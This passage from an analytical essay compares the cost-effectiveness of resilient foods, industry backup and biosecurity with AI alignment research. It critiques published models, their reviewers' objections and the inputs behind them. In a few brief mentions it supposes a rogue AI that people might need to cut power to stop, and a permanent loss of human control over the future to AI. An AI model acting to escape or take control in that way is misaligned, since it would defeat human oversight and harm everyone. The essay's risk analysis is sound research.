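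The two versions differ greatly on the smaller catastrophe. In the survey version, protection against 10% shortfalls adds 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, more than protection against nuclear war adds. In the expert version it adds 1.5 × 10⁻¹², about 1% of the total. So more than half of the survey version's value, calculated this way, depends on the belief that a 10% loss of harvests would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%. The respondents might have been thinking of a shortfall that sets off a nuclear war, which Denkenberger and colleagues mention as one route. Even so, 13% is very high for an event that occurs about once every 33 years in the same version.

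### What the full model finds

Denkenberger and colleagues compare resilient foods with alignment research at three levels of spending. Of the three, the next dollar spent on resilient foods now does by far the most good, because hardly anyone has funded the work. ALLFED had put the equivalent of less than $1 million into it, mostly in volunteers' time.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey: ratio to alignment research | Survey: confidence | Expert: ratio to alignment research | Expert: confidence |
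|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 or 4 | 93% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The ratios compare mean cost-effectiveness. The confidence levels for the last dollar and the next dollar match the published abstract; the preprint's abstract gives slightly higher levels. The preprint gives the expert version's ratio for the last dollar as 3 in its text and 4 in its table.

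The published average ratios, 20 for the survey version and 10 for the expert version, are much lower than the hand calculations suggest. Alignment research costs $58 million per basis point, which is about 110 times the survey version's $530,000 and about 76 times the expert version's $760,000.

The resilience half of the comparison can't explain the gap, because the hand calculations already make resilient foods look worse than the model does. They leave out harvest shortfalls, and they divide by the mean cost, whereas the model divides by many sampled costs and averages the results. Low costs raise that average more than high costs lower it, and this alone raises the result by a factor of about 1.4 in the survey version and 1.6 in the expert version.

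The explanation must therefore be in the alignment half. If the resilience results are roughly lognormal, their published intervals imply means of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar. Dividing these by 20 and 10 respectively gives nearly the same mean for alignment research, between 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or a little under $4 million per basis point. But the 95th percentile for alignment research is only 10⁻¹¹. A mean can be that far above the 95th percentile only if a few draws are enormous. These are probably draws in which almost nobody is working on alignment, because the model divides by the size of the field.

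The ratios of 20 and 10 may thus depend on a few draws that describe very unlikely scenarios. Denkenberger and colleagues also regard the confidence levels as more robust than the ratios. Each draw counts only once toward a confidence level, however extreme it is. The expert version can have lower ratios but higher confidence because Sandberg's ranges are narrower, so fewer of his draws fall below the results for alignment research.

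### What the reviewers questioned

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three reviews of the article in May 2023. According to its announcement, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, it chose reviewers with complementary backgrounds: a cost-effectiveness analyst, an applied probabilist and a political scientist. They gave the article overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

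The lowest came from the cost-effectiveness analyst, Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent a large part of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it, though they gave no new figure. They added that the model leaves out several ways a nuclear war might start, which would make it understate the benefit of resilient foods.

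This concession matters because if the programme costs ten times as much and achieves the same, the average ratio falls from 20 to 2 in the survey version and from 10 to 1 in the expert version. At $800 million, the programme would still cost far less than governments spend on preventing nuclear war, but it would no longer be clearly more cost-effective than alignment research by the paper's own ratios.

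Bates also doubted that the first dollars could be worth so much, because if the money funds the invention of a food, nothing useful exists until the invention is complete. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that research, planning and pilot plants are separate steps, and that cheap early research raises the chance that the rest succeeds. They are right about the first steps, since telling leaders about mushrooms and seaweed requires no invention. It's less clear that value rises smoothly with spending after that, since a half-built pilot plant produces no food.

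Another objection is the lack of a discount rate. Economists usually give less weight to later costs and benefits, and Bates thought most editors would reject an economics paper that looked so far ahead without testing a discount rate. The authors agreed that this would be valuable future work. If the benefit is spread evenly over the years of protection, a 3% discount rate removes about a quarter of it in the survey version and 60% in the expert version, where protection lasts much longer. Discounting would also reduce the value of alignment research, and the later dangerous AI arrives, the larger the reduction, so it wouldn't necessarily change which of the two is more cost-effective.

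Bates's most general complaint was that the comparison has no "do nothing" option. A mediocre case for resilient foods can look excellent beside a very poor case for alignment research, and if both did harm, the model could still recommend the less harmful one. The reply compares the result with a threshold Open Philanthropy once used, $200 trillion per world saved, which equals 0.05 basis points per billion dollars. It puts resilient foods at 500 basis points per billion, or 10,000 times better. It also gives the result as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, which is 2,000 basis points per billion, so one of the figures is wrong. Either figure would easily clear the threshold even if costs were ten times higher. The case for funding resilient foods is therefore much more robust than the case for ranking them above alignment research.

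In *Evaluation 2*, the probabilist Hanea (2023) asked whether the food and AI halves of the model are independent. The reply said they are not and listed some connections, such as that AI might become part of nuclear command systems and that a war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips. The model omits these connections because modelling them properly would have taken a long section of its own. A war that delays advanced AI by decades could make the eventual outcome better or worse, so the direction of the error is unknown.

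Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, was more worried that readers would misunderstand the results. A policymaker who sees "84% confidence" may think the figure comes from experiments or historical frequencies, but it comes from expert opinions passed through two models. He suggested adding plain phrases such as "high confidence". He also considered a conflict of interest, since three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which could gain funding from the conclusion. He thought this kind of self-advocacy was common and partly unavoidable, because the people who know a subject well enough to model it usually work on it. Janzwood disclosed that Sandberg had sat on his dissertation committee.

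That is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but disclosure doesn't correct the inputs. The expert version offers some reassurance, but Bates described it as a survey with one respondent and suspected that Sandberg had seen the other answers. According to the reply, Sandberg had not been shown the survey version's parameters, though people in such a small field may all anchor on the same early estimates.

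### Whether the food would arrive in time

The inputs don't include how fast factories and farms could change over. They relate money spent now directly to the share of long-term loss prevented, so respondents had to judge the speed themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues list the speed and cost of scaling up among the questions that still need research, and suggest modelling how much sooner large-scale production would begin with advance preparation.

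A simple calculation gives a rough deadline for scaling up resilient foods. Suppose ordinary harvests stop immediately and resilient food production rises steadily from zero to the world's full needs over one year. Resilient foods would supply half of what people eat that year, and the world's half-year of stored food would cover the rest. If the build-up took two years, the shortfall would be a full year of food, and stores would cover only half of it. Surviving crops would allow more time, as would feeding less grain to animals, making less biofuel and wasting less food. Even so, hundreds of millions more people could die if the build-up took two years instead of one.

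A build-up that fast looks easier for seaweed farms and simple greenhouses, which need a lot of labour and basic materials, than for single-cell protein, which needs specialised factories. The proposal to retrofit fish-feed factories therefore depends on how many exist when the catastrophe happens and whether anyone has tested the conversion.

Bates also objected that the model seems to assume that ships, roads and warehouses survive the war and can handle the new foods as easily as the old ones. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their cost estimate covers only preparations before the disaster, and that these would make later spending much lower than if people relied on stored food. This answers the question about cost but doesn't establish that the food could reach people.

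Dependence on electricity is a particular weakness of factories that make protein and sugar. A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere can produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables power over part of a continent. If such weapons were used in the same war that blocked the sun, the factories would lose power just when people needed them.

### Backup for lost industry

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to catastrophes that stop industry without blocking sunlight. These include electromagnetic pulses, extreme solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic that keeps so many people at home that power stations shut down. People might also cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI.

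Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $100 billion. The paper proposes a much cheaper backup in case the grids fail. About $5 million would buy ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers with their own power and printers, enough to put 80% of the world's people within a day's travel of a receiver without motor vehicles. The stations would broadcast instructions for treating water, keeping warm, making hand tools and converting cars into carts pulled by cattle or horses. Further money would go to testing the instructions on untrained people and to government plans for moving city dwellers closer to food. According to work the paper cites, farming without industry could produce enough food for everyone, but much of it would grow far from the people who need it.

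One version of the model uses a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, taken after a presentation on the subject. The other uses Sandberg's inputs. For a global loss of industry, the mean inputs give:

poll: 0.3% × 25 × 16% × 40% ÷ $30 million = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, or about $630,000 per basis point

expert: 0.09% × 20 × 7% × 3% ÷ $50 million = 7.6 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $130 million per basis point

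Sandberg is more pessimistic on every input here, so the differences compound and the two answers end up about 200 times apart. The largest difference is in the share of the loss that the backup would prevent, which is 40% in the audience poll and 3% in Sandberg's estimate. The audience chose from broad ranges, such as 10% to 100%, for the loss with and without the programme, and the paper replaced each range with a single number near the geometric mean of its endpoints before calculating the 40% reduction. Because the ranges were so broad and the audience had just heard the case for the programme, the poll can't support a precise figure.

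The poll version gives 88% confidence that the 30 millionth dollar beats alignment research, and Sandberg's version gives about 50%. Denkenberger and colleagues summarise this as a 50% to 88% probability for about $40 million of spending. For the next dollar, both versions give 99% or more, because the whole field had received less than $100,000. In Sandberg's version, the average dollar beats alignment research in about 76% of draws, even though its mean cost-effectiveness is only a fifth of alignment research's. Extreme draws for alignment research probably explain this too.

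The evidence for the whole industry programme is therefore clearly weaker than for resilient foods, where resilience comes out ahead at every level of spending with Sandberg's own inputs. The case for the radio network and basic instructions is stronger, because they are cheap and the rest of the plan depends on people hearing about it.

### Lives saved now

The case for resilient foods can also be made without an opinion about the far future. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate a cost per expected life saved of $0.20 to $400 for resilient foods in 10% shortfalls and $16 to $12,000 for alignment research. They compare these figures with GiveWell's estimate of $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes.

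Readers can check the low figures using the inputs in the table. A 3% yearly chance over 20 years, with 500 million deaths and 30% of them prevented, comes to 90 million expected lives saved for $80 million, or about $0.90 each. The calculation takes the 30% from the question about long-term harm, and 500 million deaths is a high estimate for a shortfall that the world could cover by wasting less food and feeding less to animals. People would die because food prices would rise beyond what the poorest could pay. If the true toll were 5 million, saving a life would cost about $90, or about $900 if the programme also cost ten times as much.

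That would still be at the cheap end of GiveWell's range. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that humanitarian funders, who spend around $30 billion a year, could pay for the work on these grounds alone, since food price shocks hit the people those funders already try to help.

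## From a smaller catastrophe to a smaller existential risk

Resilient foods save lives after catastrophes that some people would usually survive anyway. In a model of existential risk, their benefit counts only to the extent that a less deadly catastrophe leads to a safer long-term future. The resilience formula represents this link with the term L, the average share of far-future potential that the catastrophe destroys. L converts a disaster that people might recover from into an expected permanent loss.

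Nobody can measure this factor, because no worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed. Denkenberger and colleagues built an early version of their model around one way a catastrophe could ruin the long-term future, a collapse with no recovery, and later realised there were others. The survivors might die out, or live on but never rebuild industry. A second catastrophe might strike while they were weak. The world might also recover under worse values or a worse government, which then became permanent.

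### Whether the survivors would die out

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three catastrophes of increasing severity. In the mildest, half of all people die but infrastructure and climate stay intact, and she thinks extinction within a generation is exceedingly unlikely. In the second, 90% die and a nuclear winter follows, and she thinks extinction is still very unlikely. In the worst, 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people with ruined infrastructure and a colder climate, and she rates extinction as fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

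Much of Rodriguez's argument depends on how many separate groups of survivors there would be. Suppose 8 million people survive, one in a thousand, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. Rodriguez doesn't believe that groups of 100,000 or more would have as high as a 99% chance of dying out.

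The multiplication works only if the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that any correlation makes extinction more likely than the result suggests. If there were a 5% chance of a shock that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. So it matters what could reach all of them. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics and other disasters, concludes that no place is resilient against everything. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but even Australia would need continued trade. This supports Rodriguez's assumption of independence for a single disaster, which would hit some regions harder than others, but supports it less well for a nuclear war followed by an engineered pandemic.

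Her evidence is also thin in places. She spent five to ten hours researching how people would live without modern food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Some of this evidence counts against her conclusion, because well-equipped European expeditions starved in places where local people lived comfortably, for lack of local knowledge. She responds that many of the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers could go on feeding themselves.

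A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, is more cautious and says it is unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. Even so, it's hard to see how direct extinction could account for much of a 42% loss from nuclear war, so if that figure is right, most of the loss must have other causes.

### Whether civilization would recover

History has many examples of recovery, several of which are described in A Happier World, a video series that summarises William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people, but did little to slow Europe's technological or economic development. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, while Rome took about 1,400 years after its fall.

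These cases are weaker evidence about a global collapse than they seem. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and other societies preserved much of what Rome lost. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people. The argument for recovery after something much worse therefore depends on what resources survivors would have. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart, libraries and some trained engineers.

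Survivors of a catastrophe might lack fuel. The first industrial societies used coal that was easy to reach, and people are now burning what remains of it. A Happier World expects that 80 million people would find it incredibly hard to industrialise again without that coal. The conversion factor may therefore rise over time, as mining leaves less coal for a second attempt.

A slow recovery can also look like a permanent collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would keep blocking recovery. Exhausted coal reserves are one possible explanation, though survivors might still recover more slowly without coal.

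Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on the video's script, he said that extinction after a collapse and a collapse with no recovery are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

### A second catastrophe, or a worse world

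Rodriguez deliberately leaves out second catastrophes and lasting dictatorships, so her low estimates don't cover them. The argument for a higher conversion factor depends mainly on these two possibilities.

A natural disaster is unlikely to drive a weakened humanity extinct, because the risk of extinction from natural causes is extremely low even over many centuries. Dangers that people create matter more. A civilization that collapsed and rebuilt itself would have to live through its most dangerous period again. If the period from 1945 to the present carried a 5% existential risk, repeating it would reduce humanity's expected potential by 5% even if recovery were certain, unless the second civilization was more careful than the first. The 2025 review makes the related point that a world that avoids catastrophes keeps the resources, foresight and ability to cooperate that it would need against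 a threat of extinction.

Worse values are even harder to assess. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that a traumatised world might slide into global totalitarianism, or that people might build advanced AI soon after a war and lock in the values of that time. A lasting world government would need advanced technology and organisation, so the world would have to recover a good deal first. Nobody has much evidence about how often a recovered world would be worse than the present one. It could also be better, a possibility the survey's wording left out.

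The route also affects how much food can help. Suppose a war destroys 42% of humanity's potential, with 10 percentage points due to famine and 32 due to the fighting and the politics that follow. Food that prevented nine tenths of the famine's share would save 9 points, or 21% of the total loss, compared with the survey average of 30%. Feeding people might improve the politics too, but someone who estimates a high loss because they expect bad government should probably estimate that food would prevent a smaller share of it.

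### What the factor does to the price

The table changes the conversion factor and keeps each version's other average inputs. The figures cover one catastrophe at a time.

| Catastrophe | Conversion factor | Cost per basis point, other survey inputs | Cost per basis point, other expert inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% (survey) | $530,000 | $130,000 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 7% (expert) | $3.2 million | $760,000 |
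| Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | $22 million | $5.3 million |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0.1% | $220 million | $53 million |
| 10% harvest shortfall | 13% (survey) | $340,000 | $150,000 |
| 10% harvest shortfall | 0.03% (expert) | $150 million | $66 million |

For nuclear war, using a factor of 7% instead of 42% doesn't change the ranking if alignment research costs $58 million per basis point. Resilient foods lose their advantage only when the factor falls below 0.4% with the survey's other inputs, or below 0.1% with the expert's. Given the reviewers' doubts, the programme might cost ten times as much, which would raise those thresholds to about 4% and 1%. A reader who thinks civilization almost always recovers could reasonably choose a factor below them.

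For the harvest shortfall, the choice of factor determines whether protection or alignment research is cheaper. With the lower factor, protection against shortfalls is more expensive than alignment research in both columns. Denkenberger and colleagues found that this factor affected the survey version's result more than any other input.

The expert and survey versions differ in how steeply long-term harm rises with the size of a disaster. A war that wipes out harvests causes a food loss about ten times as large as a 10% shortfall. It does over 200 times as much lasting damage in the expert version, but only about three times as much in the survey version. Rodriguez's work supports the steeper relationship, because the risk of extinction stays low until nearly everyone is dead. The Black Death also supports it, because it killed a larger share of the world's people than a shortfall would,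 even if the shortfall caused the 500 million deaths that one estimate gives.

A shortfall could still do great long-term harm by setting off a nuclear war. For this alone to produce a 13% loss, when a full-scale nuclear war causes a 42% loss, nearly one shortfall in three would have to end in such a war. If shortfalls have a 3% chance of occurring each year, famine would then have about a 0.9% chance a year of causing nuclear war, more than the 0.6% that the survey version assumes for false alarms. In the expert version, only one shortfall in about 230 would have to end in war, which is much more plausible.

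The survey's factors also conflict with the alignment half of the same model. Over 20 years, nuclear war would remove about 5% of humanity's potential (0.6% × 20 × 42%) and harvest shortfalls almost 8% (3% × 20 × 13%), or about 13% together. But in the alignment half, total existential risk is 16% over 100 years and about a quarter of it comes from AI, which leaves 12% for all other dangers. Even if food catastrophes were the only other danger, their losses would have to be about five times smaller to fit. Respondents may have included permanent losses too small to count as existential, but the alignment half leaves out such losses, so the comparison would still be uneven. The expert version avoids this conflict because its food catastrophes remove about 3% in a century.

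That 16% matches the estimate of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at roughly one in six, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His book *The Precipice* puts the chance of one from nuclear war at about one in a thousand and from AI at one in ten. The nuclear figure already combines the chance of war with the conversion factor. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, resilient foods cost about $130 million per basis point with the survey's other inputs and $27 million with the expert's. Ord's figure for AI would lower the cost of alignment research from $58 million to about $31 million per basis point if doubling the work still averted 3% of the bad scenarios. With his estimates, the two costs are close enough that which is lower depends on the other inputs.

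Other researchers give much higher factors. Denkenberger and colleagues cite 80,000 Hours, which put the loss from nuclear war at 30% and from slow but extreme climate change at about 20%. Those figures are also judgements, and they come from the same small community as the survey.

Denkenberger and colleagues call their result robust because alignment research beat the next dollar spent on resilient foods only when they made three to five inputs pessimistic at once. But they kept each input within its own range. The expert range for nuclear war is only 5% to 10%, so their test doesn't cover values like 1% or 0.1%, which people who expect civilization to recover would choose.

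### Three layers of defence

In the three-layer model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the conversion factor is roughly the chance that resilience fails once prevention and response have failed. Because the total risk is a product of the layers' failure probabilities, a neglected layer can be the best one to fund. Suppose that spending 1% more on a layer lowers its failure probability by k%. Then, approximately:

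risk removed by the next dollar = total risk × k ÷ current spending on that layer

The total risk is the same whichever layer receives the money, so the comparison depends on each layer's k and current spending. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, including about $2 billion in 2021 through one American agency. If resilience received $10 million a year and k were equal, the next dollar spent on resilience would remove 200 times as much risk as a dollar added to a $2 billion prevention budget.

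Assuming that k is the same for each layer is a large assumption. Decades of diplomacy have taught people something about what works, while nobody has experience feeding a country through a nuclear winter. The formula also gives absurdly high values as spending approaches zero. The true starting point is well above the budget for resilient foods, because grain stores and remote farms also provide resilience, even though they aren't funded to reduce existential risk. The product therefore supports funding the neglected layer first, but it can't establish a ratio of 200.

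A low conversion factor reduces the value of prevention and resilience in the same proportion, at least for existential risk. If civilization nearly always recovers from nuclear war, the total risk is small, so work on all three layers is worth less. The money would do more against dangers from which recovery is unlikely, and most modellers put AI in that category. Preventing war still has an advantage for people alive today, because it also saves those the bombs would kill.

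### Recovery after an AI-caused disaster

The alignment formula has no conversion factor, but Sienicki and Sienicki include one for AI-caused disasters. Their accounting, in words, is:

existential risk from AI = chance of an AI-caused catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss + risk of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe

The second factor in the product plays the same role as L. They count three kinds of permanent loss: extinction, a collapse that people can never reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Survivors would have to avoid all three. Food and radio networks might help people through an AI-caused failure of power or transport, but they wouldn't restore human control. The third kind of loss includes a gradual transfer of decisions to AI without any disaster, which resilience spending does almost nothing to address.

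Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates, so their framework can't determine whether an AI-caused disaster would be easier or harder to recover from than a nuclear war. It does show that the comparison between the two kinds of spending omits severe but recoverable AI disasters. The alignment estimate counts only existential outcomes, and the resilient-food estimate covers only food catastrophes. Including these disasters would raise the estimated value of both kinds of spending.

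They also warn against judging a programme by the conversion factor alone. Suppose there is an 8% chance that AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, and a 2% chance that it causes a permanent one. A fifth of the total risk is then of a permanent catastrophe. A safety programme lowers the chance of a recoverable catastrophe to 3% and of a permanent one to 1.5%. Permanent catastrophes now make up a third of the total risk, so recovery after a catastrophe looks less likely than before. Yet existential risk has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, and the chance of any AI-caused catastrophe has fallen from 10% to 4.5%.

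Modellers can make the same mistake with nuclear war. Better warning systems might mostly prevent wars that both sides would have stopped early, so a larger share of the remaining wars would be fought to the end. A modeller who lowered the yearly probability of war but kept the old conversion factor would overstate the benefit of the warning systems. One who looked only at the new, higher factor might think the systems had made the world more dangerous. Both would get the right answer by multiplying the probability of each kind of war by its factor and adding up the results.

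## Biosecurity estimates and AI-enabled pandemics

Biodefence is also resilience spending, but the food and industry models hardly cover it. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost of lowering the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. No historical record gives the probability of such a pandemic, so they made three estimates of it. They describe all three as rough guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

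### Guessing the probability of extinction

One estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. These probabilities can be used directly in the model, but nobody had tested the participants' judgement on such questions or adjusted the results for who chose to answer.

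Another estimate, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. A 2015 risk assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative.

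The last method extrapolates from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism the factor is about 3, so an attack that kills over 5 billion people would be about 70,000 times rarer than one that kills a single person. If there is one attack a year, and an attack on that scale has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the extinction risk is about 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

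The extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 in the data Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one killed anybody, and it killed five people. The 10% also looks high beside Rodriguez's estimates, since 5 billion deaths would have left about 2 billion people alive in 2017. But both indirect methods rely on the past, when making a dangerous pathogen took rare skills. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect most future risk to come from technology that makes those skills less necessary, which neither method includes.

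### From life-years to basis points

Millett and Snyder-Beattie price a programme that would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that a century of the programme would cost about $250 billion. They assume it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1% in relative terms, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everyone would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

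The biosecurity estimates put the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ life-years, or roughly 10 billion people living for a million years. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) therefore saves an expected trillion life-years, so multiplying the estimated cost per life-year by a trillion gives the cost per basis point.

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per basis point |
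|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1.6 quadrillion |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

Two of these ranges are misleading because their ends are estimates for separate dangers, which should be added. The ends are natural and engineered pandemics in the survey, and war and terrorism in the power-law estimate. With the risks added, the survey gives a total risk of 2.05% and a cost of $122 billion per basis point, and the power law gives a cost of $13 trillion per basis point.

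The biosecurity programme looks very cheap at an eighth of a dollar per year of life, but very expensive at $122 billion per basis point, compared with the $58 million that the average inputs give for alignment research. The low cost per year of life comes entirely from the value placed on the future, and it would be a thousand times higher if humanity's expected future were a thousand years instead of a million. The programme would not have met Open Philanthropy's old threshold of $20 billion per basis point.

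Most of the roughly 2,000-fold gap in cost-effectiveness comes from the choice of biosecurity programme. The $250 billion programme costs 83 times as much as the $3 billion of alignment research it is compared with, and it averts a third as large a share of its risk as doubling alignment work does. The risk it addresses is also 2.6 times smaller than the alignment risk. The remaining factor of about three arises because the alignment figure is for the next researcher and includes credit for the people that researcher draws in, while the biosecurity figure is an average over the whole programme. Rebuilding the world's health systems has large benefits unrelated to extinction, so nobody would choose it only to reduce extinction risk.

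Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that there are much cheaper ways to lower the risk. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and a budget under $1 million a year, while the body that polices chemical weapons had $77 million. If the convention received $77 million a year for a century and this removed a twentieth of the 2% risk from engineered pandemics, each basis point of risk reduction would cost $770 million. The one-twentieth figure is invented, but the health programme would be more cost-effective only if that figure were more than 150 times too high.

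They also applied discount rates of 1% to 5%, at which distant generations hardly count. With the survey's risk estimate, the programme then costs $770 to $52,000 per life-year, which is within the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. With the other two methods, it costs $110,000 to $16 million. The case for the programme on behalf of people alive now therefore depends on trusting the survey.

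### What specific defences cost

Snyder-Beattie went on to run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within a lifetime, and described a plan that he thinks could at least halve that risk. The plan combines protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, and early detection, which would mainly allow time for its fourth part, medical countermeasures.

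The equipment is a reusable rubber respirator that filters out 99% of particles. If two people both wear one, each is exposed to about a ten-thousandth of what the other breathes out. Snyder-Beattie expects the respirators to fall to $10 each and to have a shelf life of 20 years. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested there might be a billion essential workers worldwide. Equipping them all at that price would cost $10 billion.

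Neither of them converted this into a cost per basis point, but the calculation is simple. If the 1% to 3% risk is spread evenly over 60 years, 20 years of protection covers a third of it. Halving that third removes 17 to 50 basis points, at $200 million to $600 million per basis point. This estimate attributes the whole plan's effect to the respirators and assumes an unproven price. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the respirators typically cost $20 to $40, and in storage the facepieces often last ten years and the filters five. A year of protection therefore costs at least four to eight times what Snyder-Beattie hopes. The Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins recommended that the US government start with 200,000 respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each. These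 were meant to protect essential workers in a respiratory emergency, and the costing doesn't include an estimate of extinction risk.

Equipping just one small country with respirators could provide a large part of the plan's protection against extinction. Snyder-Beattie remarks that $50 million would buy enough respirators for Norway. Equipping Norway would save less than a thousandth as many lives as equipping the world. But if a contagious disease killed everyone else and 5 million Norwegians survived, humanity would have far more survivors than the 8,000 to 80,000 at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. Respirators would protect people only if they put them on in time and had somewhere clean to eat and sleep, so the plan also includes buildings and detection.

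Cleaning the air in buildings costs far more. An early version of *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimated $214 billion for better air systems in all American commercial buildings, or $54 billion for offices and malls alone. Based on ordinary pandemic damage, it valued a 1% reduction in the risk of a pandemic twice as bad as COVID at $200 billion, so upgrading all commercial buildings would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by slightly more than 1%. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped*, a critique of work on ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms, discusses an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for improving indoor air in American public buildings. It guesses that these buildings may account for less than a tenth of transmission, in which case improving their air wouldn't stop a very contagious disease.

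As a cheaper stopgap for buildings, Snyder-Beattie suggests a germ-killing vapour that factories already make in bulk. It reduces airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold in a sealed room, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where air moves in and out. He also says nobody has worked out how to distribute it in an emergency.

Other projects aim to keep society running during a pandemic. *Speedrun*, a short investigation of better protective suits, put the cost of developing an affordable one at $30 million, with a 70% interval of $10 million to $50 million. The suits are meant to reduce panic and conflict in a very deadly pandemic, and so make collapse less likely. To match alignment research at $58 million per basis point, developing the suit would have to reduce risk by about half a basis point, and that excludes the cost of buying the suits. *Developing contingency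 plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), by researchers at ALLFED and the Oxford Biosecurity Group, uses a Monte Carlo model to compare the supply of protective equipment with the needs of workers who provide food, water and power. Some of the benefit of protecting these workers overlaps with that of backup for lost industry, because a power station is less likely to shut down if its staff have respirators.

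A donor can set a spending limit for early warning and refuges by comparing them with alignment research, at $58 million per basis point of risk removed. Metagenomic early warning means sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as sewage to detect an unknown pathogen before doctors recognise a disease. If it removed a tenth of a 2% risk, or 20 basis points, it could cost up to $1.2 billion before alignment research became cheaper. The same limit applies to a refuge that keeps a small group isolated. A refuge would look useless if judged by expected deaths, because it saves almost nobody in an ordinary pandemic, while early warning would look good judged by either expected deaths or basis points of risk removed.

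Prevention may be cheaper than any of these. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance that they would cause extinction at 1% to 2%. Nearly all the scientists in the area, including most who had wanted to make mirror bacteria, have since agreed not to. He thinks this cut the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%. If the risk fell from 1% to 0.25%, or 75 basis points, even a $100 million effort would have cost about $1.3 million per basis point, close to the resilient-food figures. Both percentages are one person's impressions, and the scientists might have dropped the idea anyway.

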